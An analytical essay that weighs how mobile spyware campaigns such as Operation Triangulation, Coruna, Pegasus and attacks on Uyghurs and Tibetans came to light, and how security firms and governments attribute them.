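The level of care was also not a reliable guide to who was attacking. The suspected Russian group left comments and full debugging records in its implant, and the attackers in Turkey took more care to conceal their work than those in Saudi Arabia. An investigator who assumed that careless attacks came from vendors' clients and careful ones from states would probably have mistaken one kind of attacker for the other in these campaigns.

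None of this establishes who built the exploit chain. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) calls it "probably government designed". Even if that is right, the builder need not have taken part in any of the four campaigns. The code used in Saudi Arabia did not account for iOS 18.7, although Apple had released that version two months earlier. Google infers that somebody may have written the code months before UNC6748 acquired or deployed it.

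Google links the Ukrainian attacks to UNC6353, which it calls a suspected Russian group. For the attacks linked to PARS Defense, it names the Turkish company but neither of its customers, possibly because it doesn't know who they are. A state that buys an exploit chain therefore appears in the record under its supplier's name, while one that uses the same chain with its own hackers may appear under its own.

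### Do security companies protect their own governments?

According to MIT Technology Review, some security companies have a quiet policy of not exposing hackers from friendly countries, for example when the company's researchers and the hackers both come from Five Eyes countries. Sometimes a company removes "friendly" malware from its customers' systems without publishing anything. Sasha Romanosky, a former Pentagon official who has studied private investigations of hacking, told the magazine that companies typically don't attribute US operations and instead "politely move aside".

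Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay counted companies' attributions and found none to the Five Eyes or Israel. This fits the explanation, although the companies may never have found an operation by any of those states.

The companies told Romanosky that working out who is behind such operations isn't their job. They may also fear losing government contracts. Several members of Google's security teams used to work for Western intelligence agencies, and some had run hacking campaigns for them. Former intelligence officers usually remain bound by secrecy rules and may be reluctant to identify methods they know from their old jobs, though they may also be unusually good at recognising those methods. The former official quoted by MIT Technology Review said Western operations have hallmarks visible even in the code.

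A company may also fear that publication will put people in danger. In 2018, Kaspersky exposed an American-led operation spying on members of ISIS and al-Qaeda in the Middle East. American officials said they lost a valuable surveillance programme as a result and that the exposure endangered soldiers. The officials had reason to stress the harm, but a company that discovers a live operation can't easily check such a claim before it publishes.

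Kaspersky, a Russian company with no apparent reason to protect the United States, did not explicitly name it in that case. It did not name anyone over Operation Triangulation either, although the FSB did. A company may therefore withhold a name for reasons other than loyalty. The technical evidence may not be strong enough to prove who the attacker was, and a company with customers in many countries may prefer to leave the accusation to governments. Kaspersky also has its own interests. It was already under heavy criticism for its relationship with the Russian government, and the United States banned its products from government systems. Kaspersky denies any special relationship with the Kremlin.

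Chinese companies have been more direct. In March 2020 the security firm Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese aviation companies, research institutes and government bodies over 11 years. In February 2022 the Chinese research group Pangu Lab published an analysis of Bvp47, a backdoor for Linux computers, and attributed it to the Equation Group, a team widely linked to the NSA. Both accusations relied heavily on leaks from the American agencies. Qihoo 360 compared the malware it had found with the CIA's Vault 7 files, and Pangu Lab used files from a leaked NSA toolkit. Neither case involved a zero-click attack on phones.

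Chinese companies have a domestic market to please, and their accusations help Beijing answer American charges of Chinese hacking. Their evidence therefore needs checking, but these motives aren't grounds for dismissing it. The same motives mean that Western reluctance to name American operations can't keep all of them anonymous. Chinese researchers who found an American implant on an official's phone could gain publicity and their government's approval, unless the government preferred to keep the discovery secret.

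### How many names are missing?

If missing names explained most of the skew, many published attacks should be unattributed. Google counted 48 unattributed zero-days for 2025, enough that they could include several operations as large as the one it stopped in 2020.

This explanation could explain less of the pattern among the eleven zero-click phone cases. Four of them, including the disputed crash logs, have no firmly named attacker. Even if top-tier agencies were responsible for all four, the seven vendor cases would still outnumber them. Top-tier agencies would account for a majority only if they were also the clients in at least two of the vendor cases.

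That is possible, because only the Graphite case has an established client. But the known victims make it unlikely in several of the other cases. A Serbian student activist, for example, is much more interesting to someone in Serbian politics than to the NSA.

These figures can't include the cases that companies clean up without telling anyone. Romanosky's account suggests that such cases exist, but it doesn't show how many involve phones. Without naming any governments, Google could at least reduce the uncertainty about its own count by stating how many of the 48 zero-days it has attributed internally.

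## Does exposure follow the tool or its user? Cases linked to the United States and Israel

The cases compared so far differ in both the tool and its users, so they can't show which of the two led to exposure. A better test would follow one tool as it passed from one user to another. If exposure depends mainly on the tool, investigators should catch it about as easily whoever uses it. If exposure depends mainly on the user, the same code might stay hidden for years with one attacker and be discovered quickly with the next.

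The closest thing to a test of whether exposure follows the tool or its user began with Operation Triangulation, the zero-click attack on the iPhones of Kaspersky's staff. Related code later appeared in Coruna, an exploit kit that a vendor's client, a suspected Russian espionage group and a criminal group all used in 2025.

### How Kaspersky caught Operation Triangulation

Kaspersky (2023) discovered the attack while monitoring its own Wi-Fi network for mobile devices, when its researchers noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones. According to Kaspersky's later account, these phones belonged to employees at its Moscow headquarters. The researchers recorded the traffic and found that a phone would contact Apple's iMessage servers, download what could have been a small attachment, and then connect to servers unrelated to Apple.

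The researchers couldn't look inside a running iPhone, so they backed up the phones and examined the backups with the Mobile Verification Toolkit, a free program that Amnesty International had released to help people find Pegasus. The toolkit sorts a phone's records by time. On infected phones, the records showed data use by BackupAgent, an obsolete program that should not run on a modern iPhone. Some message attachment folders had also changed even though they contained no files.

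The researchers used these traces to work out how the infection happened. The phone received an iMessage with a malicious attachment and processed it without alerting the owner. The attackers' code then downloaded further exploits and finally the implant, and deleted the message. The implant could record sound, track the phone's location and copy stored passwords. It did not survive a restart, but the attackers could infect the phone again.

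According to Kaspersky, the attackers used four zero-days, all of which Apple has patched. One, in font handling, let them run their first code on the phone. Another gave them control of the kernel. A third used a hardware feature that Apple had never documented to get around a protection built into its chips (Paganini, 2023, *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature*). The fourth was in the software that displays web pages.

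The investigation took more than six months. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Dissects Spyware Used in iOS Zero-Click Attacks* reports that the attackers had targeted several dozen iPhones belonging to senior employees of Kaspersky, a company that specializes in detecting malware. The oldest traces dated from 2019, and the attack was still under way when Kaspersky published its first findings in June 2023. The attackers had gone unnoticed for about four years.

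The attackers checked each phone before installing the implant and deleted much of the evidence afterwards, but Kaspersky could still reliably tell whether they had infected a phone. It relied on the same kinds of traces that investigators use to find Pegasus, and found them with a program built for that purpose.

Kaspersky's discovery is evidence against the strongest stealth claim, that a top-tier implant leaves nothing to find. The attack probably lasted so long partly because hardly anyone was checking phones. Even Kaspersky checked its own only after noticing suspicious Wi-Fi traffic. If the employees had used mobile data at work, the company's monitoring would have missed the connections.

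### Russia's accusation against the NSA and Apple

In June 2023 Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed the campaign on the NSA. Russia accused the agency of hacking "several thousand" Apple devices, including those of foreign diplomats (The Hacker News, 2026). The FSB also accused Apple of cooperating with the NSA. Apple denied this and said it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into its products.

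The attack gives little support to the charge against Apple. A company that wanted to let the NSA into its phones could have offered an easier route than a chain of four unknown flaws, and Apple fixed the flaws after Kaspersky reported them. The attackers' knowledge of the undocumented chip feature is harder to explain, but a skilled team could have discovered it by experiment or learned about it from someone who had worked on the chips.

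The charge against the NSA is more plausible. Kaspersky had exposed American hacking tools before, so its senior researchers were an obvious target for the agency. But other intelligence services would also like to know what those researchers are investigating, so the motive doesn't prove that the NSA was responsible. Kaspersky has never named a state as the attacker, and neither does *Operation Triangulation*, an entry in Malpedia, the malware catalogue run by Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation.

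Because there is no agreed attribution for the attack on Kaspersky's staff, it can even be counted among the spyware vendors' attacks. SecurityWeek's *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Likely an Update to Operation Triangulation* (2026) describes the tool as "commercial spyware", although Kaspersky has not linked it to any vendor.

The Chinese security company Antiy blames the United States. Antiy's *Airborne Delivery and Covert Penetration* (2025) points to similarities with the tools of the NSA-linked Equation Group: small programs that check a target first, separate modules for separate tasks, and server names composed of random words. These are weak clues, since other capable attackers could easily work the same way. Candiru's servers, for example, also checked targets first.

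Antiy has better evidence about a different iPhone implant, which it says it captured in 2014. The implant's settings contained an identifier that also appears in leaked NSA code. According to Antiy, the attackers delivered the implant by injecting traffic into the target's internet connection during ordinary browsing. Antiy published its analysis only after Kaspersky reported on Triangulation, and it could not tell whether the two implants were related.

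If this account is right, a security company held an American phone implant for about nine years without telling the public. The fourth explanation predicts such cases, although here the company that kept quiet was Chinese. Antiy has an interest in the story because it presents its research as part of a struggle against American hacking. Confirmation from another laboratory would make the account much more convincing.

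### China's claim about its time service

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which supplies the country's standard time. The ministry said the NSA had got in through staff phones by exploiting a foreign brand's messaging service, but did not name the brand, according to Fortune (2025).

CNCERT, China's national computer emergency centre, then published a technical report, which appears in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*. It identifies the phone attack as Triangulation and gives this sequence of events:

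| Date | What CNCERT says the NSA did |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2022 to 11 April 2023 | Stole data from more than ten staff devices |
| September 2022 | Took the login for an office computer from a network administrator's phone |
| 11 April to 3 August 2023 | Logged in to that computer remotely more than 80 times |
| August 2023 to June 2024 | Installed its own tools and spread to other systems |

Some of this fits what is known. The dates fall within the period when Triangulation was active, the Center is a likely target for a foreign intelligence service, and an administrator's phone would be a sensible way into its network.

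But the report contains almost nothing about how CNCERT identified the phone attack. Its technical evidence is about the tools on the Center's computers. One of these tools closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit leaked in 2017. CNCERT dates parts of the tool to between 2016 and 2018, so if the dates are genuine, some of it predates the leak. However, anyone can alter the date recorded in a program, and since 2017 other attackers have been able to build on the leaked toolkit.

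CNCERT reached the much-quoted figure of 42 American cyber weapons by counting modules and malicious files along with complete tools, but it describes only three main tools.

The Chinese accounts differ slightly on dates. China Daily, relaying the ministry, says the phone attack began on 25 March 2022, a day later than CNCERT says, and that use of the stolen logins began on 18 April 2023 instead of 11 April. These differences are easy to explain and do little to undermine the claim, but the missing phone evidence is a more serious weakness. Kaspersky had publicly described Triangulation more than two years earlier, so Chinese investigators could have used its findings to identify a real infection, but the ministry could also have used a famous name to strengthen its case.

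On the published evidence, it is plausible that somebody hacked the Center's computers with NSA-like tools, and possible but unproven that somebody used Triangulation against its staff. Kaspersky or another laboratory could settle the second point by checking backups of the affected phones for the known traces of Triangulation.

Even if everything CNCERT says is true, the case is mixed evidence of the NSA's stealth. The intruders kept their access for more than two years. But according to CNCERT, at one stage they had to switch off the computer's antivirus software before each use of a tool, which an alert administrator might notice.

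### Coruna in three sets of hands

Google found the Coruna exploit kit in pieces. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits arranged in five complete chains that together covered iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, versions Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023.

In February 2025 Google captured parts of one exploit chain that a client of a surveillance company was using against selected targets. Google named neither the company nor the client. That summer it saw the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including shops and local services. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that also used DarkSword, used these sites to deliver the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area.

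At the end of the year, the code appeared on a large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. Google attributes the sites to UNC6691, a criminal group operating from China. They tried to exploit any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location. The implant searched for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account". Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) quotes iVerify calling the activity the "first known mass iOS attack" of its kind.

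Coruna was not a zero-click attack, because the visitor had to open a web page. An invisible frame on the page then loaded the exploits without the visitor tapping anything else. A Triangulation message, by contrast, reached the phone without any action by its owner.

This difference also makes malicious web pages easier for investigators to find than malicious iMessages. A page has to stay online to reach its visitors, who can include security researchers, while an iMessage goes to one phone and then disappears. The Hacker News reports that investigators have identified more than 50 web domains that delivered Coruna.

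Many of Coruna's victims had not updated their phones. The browser flaw that Google saw in all three campaigns was once a zero-day, but Apple had patched it in January 2024, more than a year before Google saw the first campaign.

### Code that outlived its exposure

Coruna exploited two of the four flaws that Triangulation had used as zero-days. This overlap alone proved little, because both flaws had been public since 2023. Kaspersky researcher Boris Larin told The Hacker News that any skilled team could have written its own exploits for them, and that there was no evidence of shared code.

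Kaspersky changed its mind after downloading and decrypting the whole kit, which was possible because some of the links that delivered Coruna still worked. Kaspersky's *Coruna*, published later in March 2026, concludes that one of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation.

The best clue that all five kernel exploits come from the same source code is a set of checks in the older exploit that seem to serve no purpose. Before it runs, the exploit looks for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in autumn 2023. It could not work on iOS 17.2, because Apple had fixed the flaws it relies on in a test version of iOS 16.5, after Kaspersky reported them. Shared source code would explain the checks, since a developer who added them for the newer exploits would also have put them into the old one when rebuilding the kit.

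Kaspersky had not seen the other four kernel exploits in Triangulation, and two of them were written after that operation became public. The developers therefore lost some exploits when the operation was exposed, but work on the underlying framework continued.

It is less clear who continued the work. Kaspersky assumes that Coruna is an updated version of the framework behind Triangulation. The original developers are the most likely to have updated it, but anyone who obtained the source code could have. Kaspersky's comparison shows that the two tools are related, but not that the same people used them or that Coruna's three known users were involved in the attack on Kaspersky.

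### The trail to Trenchant

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops hacking tools. Two former employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant built at least part of Coruna. According to The Hacker News, Trenchant sells its tools only to the US government and its allies, including the other four members of the Five Eyes.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Google found that native English speakers had written the comments in the code. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, who told WIRED that Coruna had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other tools "publicly attributed to the US government". The security researcher Costin Raiu noted that several of the exploits have bird names, such as cassowary and terrorbird, and that Trenchant also uses bird names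 internally.

Many programmers outside the United States write good English, and developers anywhere could name an exploit after a bird. The former employees' account deserves more weight, because they could have seen the code in their jobs. But only two people gave that account of a secret project, and "in part" means that others may also have written the code. Schneier introduces their account by saying that Coruna is "definitely of US origin", but this evidence doesn't justify that certainty.

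There is also a known leak from Trenchant. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. CyberScoop reports that he admitted taking at least eight exploits or parts of exploits, which prosecutors said were meant only for the US government and its allies. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

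Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. He told the court about depression, burnout and money problems, according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) dates the thefts to between 2022 and 2025 and puts his employer's estimated loss at $35 million.

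The dates are consistent with Williams having leaked Coruna. The newest software it checks for dates from December 2023, when Williams was still stealing, and Google first saw it in February 2025. A sale to the Russian broker Operation Zero would also explain how a suspected Russian group obtained it. But nobody has shown publicly that Coruna was among the material he sold. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, and Operation Zero may have had other sources.

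The surveillance company's role is also unclear. It may have bought the kit second-hand, as the later users apparently did. Or the company may have been Trenchant itself, with an allied government as its client. In that case, Google first saw the kit being used by a top-tier agency, and the public record lists that use under a vendor. Google could settle this by naming the company.

If Trenchant did write the shared code, the case for a Five Eyes agency behind Triangulation becomes stronger. The oldest known infections date from 2019, three years before the thefts that Williams admitted, so his sales can't explain how the attackers first got the code. But the argument depends on three uncertain claims. For illustration, if there is a 95% chance that Kaspersky is right about the shared code, a 75% chance that Trenchant wrote it, and an 85% chance that only Five Eyes governments were using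 it in 2019, the chance that all three are true is about 61%. The conclusion could still be right if one of the claims is wrong. Even if a Five Eyes agency was responsible, the evidence would not show which of the five countries attacked Kaspersky.

### What changed as the code spread

The more widely attackers used Coruna, the more of it Google recovered:

| Period | User | People at risk | What investigators recovered |
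|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 (Triangulation) | Unknown | Several dozen Kaspersky iPhones confirmed as targets; several thousand devices according to Russia | Four zero-days and the implant |
| February 2025 | A vendor's client | Selected targets | Parts of one exploit chain |
| Summer 2025 | Suspected Russian group | Selected iPhone users on hacked Ukrainian websites | Three browser exploits |
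| End of 2025 | Criminals in China | Any vulnerable iPhone that visited one of the fake websites | All 23 exploits, the implant and the developers' own names for the exploits |

The criminals did more than any other user to expose the kit. They offered it to every iPhone that visited their sites, so Google could collect a few hundred samples. On one site they left a debug version, meant for testing, from which Google learned the kit's name, Coruna. By March 2026 the kit was so well known that the US agency CISA had ordered federal agencies to fix three of the flaws it exploited.

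This supports the first explanation, that a tool with many users and targets is more likely to be exposed. It also shows that a fingerprint helps identify later attacks, since Google recognised the code in Ukraine and China after seeing it in February.

Triangulation fits the pattern less well. Investigators recovered a great deal of evidence from a small group of known victims because those victims were malware researchers who could spend months examining their own phones. If the attackers had avoided security companies, the campaign might still be unknown. This supports the second explanation, which concerns whose phones investigators examine.

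The case is only modest evidence of superior stealth. The attackers stayed hidden for four years, but the infected phones contained traces that a free program could find. The conclusion also depends on how many people they targeted. Russia says several thousand devices were infected, though no independent investigator has confirmed this. If the figure is right, the attackers used the tool widely. At an illustrative exposure rate of 0.1% per infection, 3,000 independent infections would have about a 95% chance of at least one exposure. To stay hidden for years at that scale, the attackers would probably have needed a much lower rate, or victims who kept quiet.

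These cases also give some support to the fourth explanation. The public still doesn't know who attacked Kaspersky, which company supplied Coruna's first known user, or who that user was. Google presumably knows more about that company and user than it has published.

One family of code is weak evidence for any of this, partly because several things changed at once. The attackers moved from private messages to web pages, which Google can inspect much more easily. Their exploits were also older by 2025, and attackers have less reason to protect a patched flaw than a zero-day. Either change could have made the later attacks easier to find even if the number of targets hadn't changed.

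The other problem is that this family is known only because it was exposed. If an agency has used another framework since 2019 and kept it from reaching brokers or the phones of a security company's staff, outsiders cannot compare it with Triangulation. A stronger test would need several tools whose narrow and broad uses were both known. DarkSword also passed between several attackers, but there is no public record of a single agency having sole use of it earlier.

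### Pegasus on Palestinian phones

Israel offers a different comparison, between an operation that investigators know through its tool and one that the public knows through its user.

In November 2021 Front Line Defenders, a human rights group based in Ireland, reported finding Pegasus on the phones of six Palestinian activists. The Citizen Lab and Amnesty International confirmed the results. The investigation had begun a few weeks earlier, when the Palestinian rights organisation Al-Haq asked for help with an employee's phone. Attackers had infected the activists' phones between July 2020 and April 2021.

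The investigators did not name the client. Suspicion fell on Israel because some of the victims worked for organisations that Israel had declared terrorist groups in October 2021, and because four of the phones used Israeli numbers. NSO Group had said that the versions of Pegasus it exported could not be used against Israeli numbers, which would leave an Israeli agency as the most likely user. That inference relies on NSO's description of its product, and Israel has not acknowledged hacking the phones.

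If Israel was responsible, one of the world's strongest hacking states appears in this case only as the suspected client of a vendor.

### Israel and the phones of Iranian guards

The public learned of an Israeli operation against Iranian officials from press reporting instead. On 16 June 2025, during the war between the two countries, Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker 100 feet below a mountain slope in Tehran. Israel bombed the bunker. The leaders survived, but several guards died, according to L'Orient Today. In August, The New York Times reported, in an article also carried by Deccan Herald, that Israel had located the meeting by hacking the phones of bodyguards waiting outside.

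Senior Iranian officials had stopped carrying phones, but the people around them had not. Iran International's *Israel tracked top Iranian officials by hacking bodyguards’ phones* (2025) quotes a former Iranian official as saying that guards and drivers did not take precautions seriously and that Israel traced most of its targets this way.

This account rests on interviews. According to Ynet's *The weak link*, it draws on the findings of an Iranian intelligence inquiry, and Israeli sources confirmed most of the information. Confirmation from both sides makes the account more credible than an accusation by one, but both have reasons to prefer this version. Israeli officials may want Iran's leaders to distrust every phone near them, and Iranian officials may find it less embarrassing to blame careless guards than to admit there were spies in the government.

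None of the press accounts identifies an exploit or an implant. Israel may have used a zero-click attack or sent the guards a link. "Hacking" could also mean that it got the phones' locations from a telephone company or an app, which may have left nothing to find on the phones. The case shows that Israel can use phones to track well-protected people, but it can't be counted as a known zero-click attack.

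Another report about Iran supports the substitution claim. The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (2026) cites the Financial Times, whose sources said that Israel had followed the guards of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, through Tehran's traffic cameras. With that access, an agency can see when a guard arrives at work without putting an implant on his phone.

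Investigators found Pegasus on the Palestinian activists' phones but can only suspect who used it. In the Iranian case, officials have named the user, but nobody has published the tool. The Palestinian activists took their phones to a group that publishes its findings, while any phones recovered from the Iranian guards probably went to their own government's investigators. That difference could explain why only Pegasus was exposed, so the two cases don't show that Israel's own tools are harder to catch.

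## Does exposure follow the victims? Cases linked to China

Most known Pegasus cases combine a government that buys its phone-hacking tools with a victim who is a journalist, activist or opposition politician, so it is hard to tell whether the attacks came to light because of the attacker or the victim. China's attacks help separate the two explanations because China has top-tier agencies, but many of its known targets are Uyghurs and Tibetans, two minorities with politically active communities in exile. Attacks on these communities should rarely come to light if a strong state's skill keeps its attacks hidden, but they should come to light despite that skill if exposure depends more on who the victims are.

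Researchers have repeatedly exposed phone attacks on Uyghurs and Tibetans since 2019, but those attacks worked only if the victim opened a page, tapped a link or installed an app. The best-known suspected Chinese zero-click attack, on prominent people in the United States and Europe, may not have been an attack.

### iPhone exploits on Uyghur websites

Early in 2019 Google's Threat Analysis Group found a small collection of hacked websites that attacked their visitors' iPhones. Beer (2019), of Google Project Zero, described the attacks that August. Opening a page was enough for the server to attack the phone, and it did not select its targets. If the exploits worked, they installed an implant that could copy iMessages and photos and report the phone's location in real time. Google estimated that the sites had thousands of visitors a week.

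The group collected five exploit chains, which together covered almost every version from iOS 10 to iOS 12. The chains exploited 14 flaws: seven in the web browser, five in the kernel and two that let the attackers escape the sandbox. The newest chain used two zero-days. Google reported these to Apple on 1 February 2019 with a seven-day deadline, and Apple patched them on 7 February.

Beer did not name the attackers or the community they targeted. According to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese hacking group targets Uyghur and Tibetan diaspora's smartphones*, sources told TechCrunch that a state, probably China, was responsible. Days after Beer's post, the security company Volexity reported that hackers had compromised at least 11 Uyghur websites and used them to infect Android phones. CyberScoop's *Researchers uncover malicious sites targeting China's Uighur population* reports that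 Volexity blamed two groups with Chinese ties but did not directly accuse Beijing. China's national firewall blocks all 11 sites, so the victims were mostly Uyghurs abroad.

The attackers apparently saw what Google published. Shortly afterward, three of the web addresses in Volexity's research went offline, and most of the malicious code disappeared from the hacked sites.

CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, considered state involvement almost certain because of the campaign's cost and persistence (*Large scale and powerful cyber surveillance by China*, 2019). Any rich state could afford such a campaign, but the choice of victims is better evidence of China's involvement, since few other governments would use iPhone zero-days against Uyghur exiles.

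### Two years or two months?

Apple disputed Google's account. In *A message about iOS security* (2019), Apple said the attacks used fewer than a dozen websites, all focused on the Uyghur community, and lasted about two months, not two years. It also said it was already fixing the flaws when Google approached it, and finished 10 days after learning of them. Ten days before the patch was 28 January, a few days before Google's report, which is consistent with Apple's account.

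Google and Apple may have been measuring different things. Google based its two-year figure on the exploits. Beer (2019), in *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 1*, argued that the attackers wrote each chain around the time of the iOS version it attacked, and that the earliest had probably been active since September 2016. Apple's two-month figure is for how long the websites were attacking visitors. The attackers could have had working exploits for two years but placed them on these sites only near the end. Apple's statement gives no evidence for its figure, so outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy.

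The difference affects how surprising the discovery was. At 2,000 visits a week, the sites would have received about 16,000 visits in two months or 208,000 in two years. If each visit had an illustrative 0.01% chance of leading to exposure, the chance of discovery would be about 80% over two months, and discovery would be practically certain over two years. If Google is right that the attacks lasted two years, the risk per visit must have been much lower than 0.01%.

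A state might accept such a risk with expensive exploits in order to watch an entire ethnic group. Axios' *A new window onto China's Uighur spying* (2019) argues that using them so broadly makes economic sense only for a wealthy government with that goal. Beer pointed out that once an attacker has paid for an exploit chain, using it on one more person costs very little. He also warned that Google had seen a failure by the attackers, and that other campaigns were almost certainly still undiscovered.

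### Poison Carp: exploit links for Tibetan leaders

The attacks on Tibetans were much narrower. Citizen Lab's *Missing Link* (2019) documents 17 attempts, 15 of them within four days in November 2018. The targets worked for the Dalai Lama's private office, the Tibetan government and parliament in exile, and human rights groups, and most held senior posts. Citizen Lab calls the attacker Poison Carp.

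The attackers chose their targets individually and talked to them on WhatsApp under seven false identities. One posed as an Amnesty International researcher who wanted to verify a report of a self-immolation in Tibet. When the target replied, the attacker sent a link to a page with iPhone exploits and kept chatting when the first link failed. Targets remembered tapping the link in eight of the first 15 attempts. None of their phones was infected, because the exploits did not work on the software they were running.

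These were one-click attacks, so the targets had messages they could show to others. Tibetan organisations had recently formed an emergency response team, TibCERT, which passed the messages to the Citizen Lab with the targets' consent. The researchers opened the links and collected one iPhone exploit chain, eight Android browser exploits and an implant for each system, even though none of the known targets' phones had been infected.

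Apple told the Citizen Lab that the part of the iPhone chain that took control of the system was identical to part of one of the five chains Google had found. The implant also looked like an earlier version of the one Google had found. Volexity had seen one of Poison Carp's web addresses in the code of a hacked Uyghur site. The Citizen Lab concluded that one operator, or several working closely together, was probably behind all three sets of attacks.

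The November implant was also unfinished. It could upload a phone's data but had little ability to receive commands from its server, whereas the version Google analysed could carry out many commands. If Google's version was newer, as the Citizen Lab suspects, the attackers had probably been using it for less than two years. That slightly supports Apple's shorter estimate for the websites, although the attackers could have used an older implant before it.

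Poison Carp was careful in some respects but not others. It encrypted the iPhone exploits in transit so that anyone who recorded the traffic could not reconstruct them, but its iPhone implant sent stolen data without encryption. Apple had patched the flaws in the iPhone exploit chain four months before the first attempts. At least four of the eight Android exploits came from code that security researchers had published. Someone posing as a New York Times reporter sent an iPhone exploit to an Android user and had to follow it with another link.

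The exposure of the Tibetan attacks is hard to explain by a long target list, because seventeen attempts gave investigators few chances to detect them. The attackers were caught because the recipients could see the messages and had somewhere to take them. This supports the second explanation, that exposure depends on who the victims are and who examines their phones.

### From exploits to fake apps

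Exposure interrupted the attackers only briefly. The group Volexity had named Evil Eye went quiet in 2019, then returned to several of the same Uyghur sites in January 2020, according to SecurityWeek. This time it targeted iPhones running iOS 12.3 to 12.3.2, using an exploit for a browser flaw that Apple had patched the previous summer.

Most of the later cases involved apps that the victims installed themselves. In 2022 the security company Lookout reported finding two kinds of spyware in Uyghur-language Android apps, with infected copies dating from 2018 onwards, according to *Chinese spyware targets Uyghurs through apps*. One was a new version of MOONSHINE, the Android spyware that Poison Carp had used. The other was BadBazaar. Security Affairs' *Long-running surveillance campaigns target Uyghurs with BadBazaar and MOONSHINE spyware* reports that Lookout found BadBazaar after another research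 group posted on Twitter about a malicious English-Uyghur dictionary, and that Lookout attributed the spyware to the China-linked group APT15. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected what he called "wild guesses and malicious slurs".

In 2023 Volexity found that Evil Eye, which it had renamed EvilBamboo, was still attacking the phones of Tibetans, Uyghurs and Taiwanese, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked EvilBamboo Targets Mobiles*. Besides using malicious apps, the group still created fake websites to deliver exploits, according to an abstract of Volexity's research for the security conference LABScon.

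Governments have since joined in with NCSC UK's *BADBAZAAR and MOONSHINE* (2025), a joint warning from agencies in the Five Eyes countries and Germany. According to The Japan Times (2025), it points to a contractor in Chengdu with reported ties to China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A Chinese-language edition, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *BADBAZAAR and MOONSHINE* (2026), describes TibetOne, a malicious iPhone app that got into Apple's App Store but is no longer available there. The attackers advertised it on Telegram and built a matching website that promised Tibetan culture and reading.

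These warnings are another way that attacks get exposed. The US National Security Agency, which helped publish them, can watch Chinese hackers and has a reason to embarrass their government, and publicly accusing it of spying on exiles is an easy way to do so.

Labeling the contractor "Chinese state" can also mislead, because a local firm that works for the police may be much less capable than the units that spy on foreign governments. The firm's exposure shows that attacks by a strong state's suppliers can be discovered, but it is weaker evidence about attacks by that state's best hackers.

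### NICKNAME: a rare crash in iMessage

In June 2025, iVerify's *What's in a (Nick)name* described a possible attack on a very different group of people, and a flaw in how iPhones process changes to a contact's name and picture. iMessage users can choose a name and photo to share with others. When they change either one, the recipient's phone receives a "nickname update" and processes it without the recipient doing anything.

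On a few phones, the program that manages iMessage traffic crashed while processing these updates. iVerify's researchers compared two versions of Apple's software and found a likely cause. One part of the program could read a list of updates while another part was changing it, so the program might use memory it had already released. iVerify believes an attacker could trigger the flaw by sending many updates in quick succession, then use it as one step in a longer exploit chain. The company did not find the rest of such a chain or demonstrate a working attack.

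The crash data came from nearly 50,000 phones between April 2024 and January 2025. iVerify gives three different figures for how rare the crash was, all as shares of log files rather than phones. A table in its technical report gives 0.0016% of crash-related files, the report's text gives less than 0.001%, and the company's blog post, iVerify (2025), gives 0.0001%.

iVerify's main argument is that the crash appeared only on phones belonging to people who were likely targets. They worked for political campaigns, media organisations, governments and technology companies, including at least one AI company. One was a senior government official in the European Union, who received a threat notification from Apple about 30 days after the crash.

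How much this pattern proves depends on how many of iVerify's users belong to such organisations. Suppose a harmless bug strikes four phones at random:

| Share of users in the higher-risk groups | Chance that all four phones belong to them |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 1 in 160,000 |
| 20% | about 1 in 600 |
| 50% | about 1 in 16 |

iVerify says that the overwhelming majority of its users are ordinary people, but it includes employees of technology companies and government agencies among them. It does not say what share would have counted as likely targets. The crash may also be more common among people with many contacts, such as campaign staff and journalists, because they receive more nickname updates. In that case a harmless bug would produce some of the same pattern.

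### How many phones?

Accounts of the NICKNAME case differ on the number of phones. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* and SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* both report six possible targets but describe them differently.

| Source | Possible targets | Phones with the crash pattern | Phones with signs of a successful attack |
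|---|---|---|---|
| iVerify's technical report | No total | No total | At least one |
| iVerify's blog post | Six | Four | Two in one passage, one in another |
| Axios | Six | Three | Not stated |
| SecurityWeek | Six | Four | The other two |

The count of six comes from the blog post. SecurityWeek's division into four and "the other two" is probably wrong, because the phone that iVerify examined most closely had both the crash and possible signs of a successful attack. If that phone is in both groups, they cover at most five phones, so at least one of the six had neither the crash nor those signs. The post gives no reason why iVerify counted such a phone as a target.

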